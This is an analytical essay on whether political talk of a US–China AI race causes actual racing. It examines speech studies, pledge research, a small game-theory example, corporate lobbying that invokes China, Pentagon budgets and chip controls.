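The largest study of what politicians say about AI is *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers about 1.5 million substantive speeches in 33 parliaments. It identifies 19,411 of them (1.3%) as possibly about AI, and 5,317 as about AI and work. The study compares how often parties, governments and oppositions discuss AI, and whether they see it as a threat or an opportunity. It doesn't connect the speeches to budgets. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) similarly examines official strategies and speeches from thirteen African countries, and warns that these show how governments present AI, not what they carry out. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes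 software that finds phrases such as "AI rivalry" and "robotic arms race" in news and other public texts. In principle, it could track monthly whether a government's language is becoming more competitive.

Spending is harder to measure because American spending records often contain little description of what the government bought, as Michael Page of CSET explained in a presentation summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). Agencies may also rebrand old programmes with AI keywords, which makes growth look larger than it is. This is a serious problem for any comparison of speeches with budgets. If a president talks constantly about AI, his ministries have a reason to put "AI" in the names of their programmes, and a researcher would then find that speeches predict AI spending even if only the names had changed.

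Political scientists have studied election promises much more thoroughly than leaders' claims about AI. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, using common definitions. Parties that entered government were significantly more likely to fulfil their pledges than parties that didn't, and parties governing alone had the best records, with or without a majority in parliament. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson) found that governments act on a majority of their pledges in most countries, most of the time.

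This is a reason not to assume that all political talk is empty, but it applies imperfectly to AI. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a prediction, not a pledge, so a leader can't break it. Funding announcements are closer to election pledges, but a simple count of promises kept can still overstate how far governments acted on them. A researcher would probably count India's promise of an AI mission as at least partly kept, even though the government had delivered at most 20% of the money. Pledge studies also mostly measure whether a governing party keeps its own promises, and the party that shelved the British supercomputer had never promised it.

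AI promises are probably also harder to keep than many others. Petry and Duval, who study Canadian parties, expected that pledges to preserve the status quo would be easier to fulfil than pledges to change policy, and that pledges to raise taxes would be especially difficult. A large AI programme changes policy, and somebody has to pay for it years after it is announced.

In research on threats between states, Quek's experiments and the survey of Israeli legislators measured whether observers found a signal credible. Credibility matters a great deal for how rivals react to a speech about AI, but these studies don't show how often the speaker follows through.

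### How talk could start a race

A leader's speech can affect what a rival does even if it changes nothing at home. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a danger in its own right. They accepted that it partly reflected real events, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world. But they argued that both the talk and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation, which assumes that descriptions affect conduct.

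Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, according to Transformer, calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If politicians in one country say that a rival is racing, their government may speed up to be safe. The rival, seeing faster work and tighter secrecy but not the fear behind them, may then speed up too, which would make the politicians' claim true.

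Whether this can happen depends on what a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose two governments each choose between restraint and racing, and one values the four possible outcomes as follows, on an invented scale.

| Its own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If this government puts the chance that its rival will race at 20%, holding back is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average. Racing is worth (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 2) = 2.8, so it holds back. At 40%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so it races. Racing becomes the better choice once the estimated chance exceeds one in three. Alarming speeches could raise a government's estimate above that level even if the rival had no plans to race, and the rival may be making the same calculation.

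Now suppose the government thinks the winner will dominate the world, and so values racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better than holding back whatever the rival does, so rumours about the rival's plans no longer affect the government's choice.

The claim "China is racing towards AGI" makes China seem more likely to race, while "whoever wins AI wins" makes winning seem more valuable. Inspections, or simply better knowledge of China, could calm a government that fears its rival's plans. But a government that expects the winner to rule the world would need to be persuaded that a lead won't last or can't be turned into lasting power, as Ding, Fearon and Branwen argue in different ways.

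The atomic bomb project shows that a country can race hard against a rival that is making little effort, as Germany turned out to be. But the United States was at war with Germany, so it had stronger reasons for alarm than a speech would have given it.

### Whether the prophecy has come true in China

If talk of an AI race were enough to cause one, one would expect nine years of it in the United States to have had some effect on Beijing by now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little effect. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting as if it means to reach superintelligence before the United States. To them, Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls doesn't look like consistent racing either. They worry,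 however, that China may yet feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold.

There are some hints that talk of a race causes racing. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained about the plan's first line, which puts the United States in a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how talk of a race would cause racing, by weakening people in the rival country who favour restraint.

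Based on the evidence so far, race talk has probably made cooperation harder to defend in both countries, but nobody has shown that it made China race.

### What companies got from the race story

American companies have used the race with China to ask for many different things. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces this practice and is a source for the Transformer article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells data and software to the armed forces, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

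OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan and brought it into every policy proposal. The company cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, have the government buy more AI, and relax copyright limits on training data. It warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri reports. Google wrote in its comments that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition.

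Abiri calls the underlying argument, that a country must give up safety oversight to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it fails even on its own terms, because if rivals can copy an advance within months, a country permanently loses its safeguards for only a brief lead. Ding dismisses a related claim, that American regulation would let China race ahead.

Companies made a gentler version of this argument in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies what it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the senators for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The hearings also included a warning against copying China's model of regulation.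 AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that large AI companies now seem too strategically important to fail.

These examples show that companies had a motive to use the story and did use it, but they are weaker evidence that it worked. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, but both companies sold products that the Pentagon might have wanted anyway. Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done, but there are some large exceptions. The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI invoked China and got nothing. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban from its bill.

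Talk of a race can also support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China can't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia wants looser ones so that the world runs on American chips. Both say their policy would help America win. Such talk therefore can't determine which policy a government chooses, though it may help keep both on the agenda and push cooperation with China off it.

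Companies that say AI will decide who rules the world may also invite more government oversight of their own products. In the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), a critic of both the safety and race arguments points out that tying AI to national security encourages the government to review and license American AI.

Transformer has a potential conflict of interest because its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The article discloses this and still criticises the policy.

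### From China's plan to the Pentagon's budget

A series of American warnings links China's AI plan of July 2017 to larger Pentagon budget requests for AI. Soon after the plan appeared, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the United States was on the brink of a technological contest at least as important as the space race. In 2019 Defence Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI. The NSCAI wrote in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

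The evidence that China's plan affected American speech is stronger than the evidence that it affected American spending. Esper and the commission cited China, so the plan clearly affected what Americans said. But Transformer places the budget figures after the speeches without showing that one caused the other. The Pentagon sent Congress its 2021 request in early 2020, a year before the commission's final report, so the report can't have started the increase. The 2024 request was also less than a quarter of the $8 billion that the commission wanted for 2025, so if fear of China's plan raised the budget, it didn't raise it much.

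OpenAI's comments influenced at most the details of Trump's AI Action Plan. The company asked for faster building and more government use of AI to beat China, and four months later the administration published a plan that included both and justified them by citing a race. But Trump had already made American dominance in AI official policy on 23 January 2025, seven weeks before OpenAI sent its comments.

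### Rivalry that doesn't depend on talk

Some analysts think this focus on stories overlooks an obvious conflict between the United States and China, which would exist even if everyone stopped talking about a race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that the two countries compete over technology because they want different world orders. It says Beijing accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid their obligations and protect its own companies. On this view, race talk describes the existing conflict, though it sometimes exaggerates it.

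Policy also has effects that speeches cannot have. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded with models that need less computing power and with chips that complied with the rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls provoke Chinese retaliation and each side then looks for more leverage. China's push for its own chips began in earnest after American sanctions on ZTE that had little to do with AI. If China does start to race, historians could reasonably blame the chip controls much more than the speeches.

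This reply is right about causes outside the rhetoric, but talk of a race could still be self-fulfilling. Some of the officials who wrote the chip controls seem to have believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate, and later officials believed it more strongly. Such talk may therefore have persuaded Americans to restrict chips, which then gave China a reason to compete harder. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute the story largely to officials and pundits who see AI's military uses as vital to national security. They also report critics' charge that the story exaggerates China's abilities and reinforces itself.

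### Why correlation can't settle it

AI budgets could rise whenever leaders talk more about a race without the talk causing the increase. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have caused both, by impressing politicians and persuading ministries to buy AI. Spending decisions could also lead to the talk, since an official who has already decided to spend money on AI will look for a popular reason. Some of the increase could be old programmes with new names.

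The absence of a correlation would be no more conclusive, because racing includes accepting more risk as well as spending more. A government that believes it is in a race can cancel safety rules, override state laws and speed up permits without spending much. Trump did some of each. He also talked more about winning than any president before him, while his first budget asked for about 15% less for federal AI research than Biden's last one. Anyone who measured only budgets could conclude that talk doesn't produce racing, and would miss the risk-taking that most worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

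Case studies get closer to the mechanism but have a similar weakness. In *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) compare the United States, China and the European Union in pairs and conclude that their clashing national stories produce clashing policies. But a country's interests could produce both its story and its policy, and three powers are too few to separate the effect of stories from the effect of interests.

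An experiment could isolate part of the effect of race talk. Researchers could give one randomly chosen group of legislators a briefing that describes China as racing to AGI, give another group a briefing on China's adoption targets, and ask both how much they would spend and which safety rules they would drop. This would measure only what politicians say they would do. The best evidence about their actual decisions would be internal papers in which officials privately explain to each other why they want the money. Historians have such records for Roosevelt and the atomic bomb, but most of the equivalent papers on AI are still secret.
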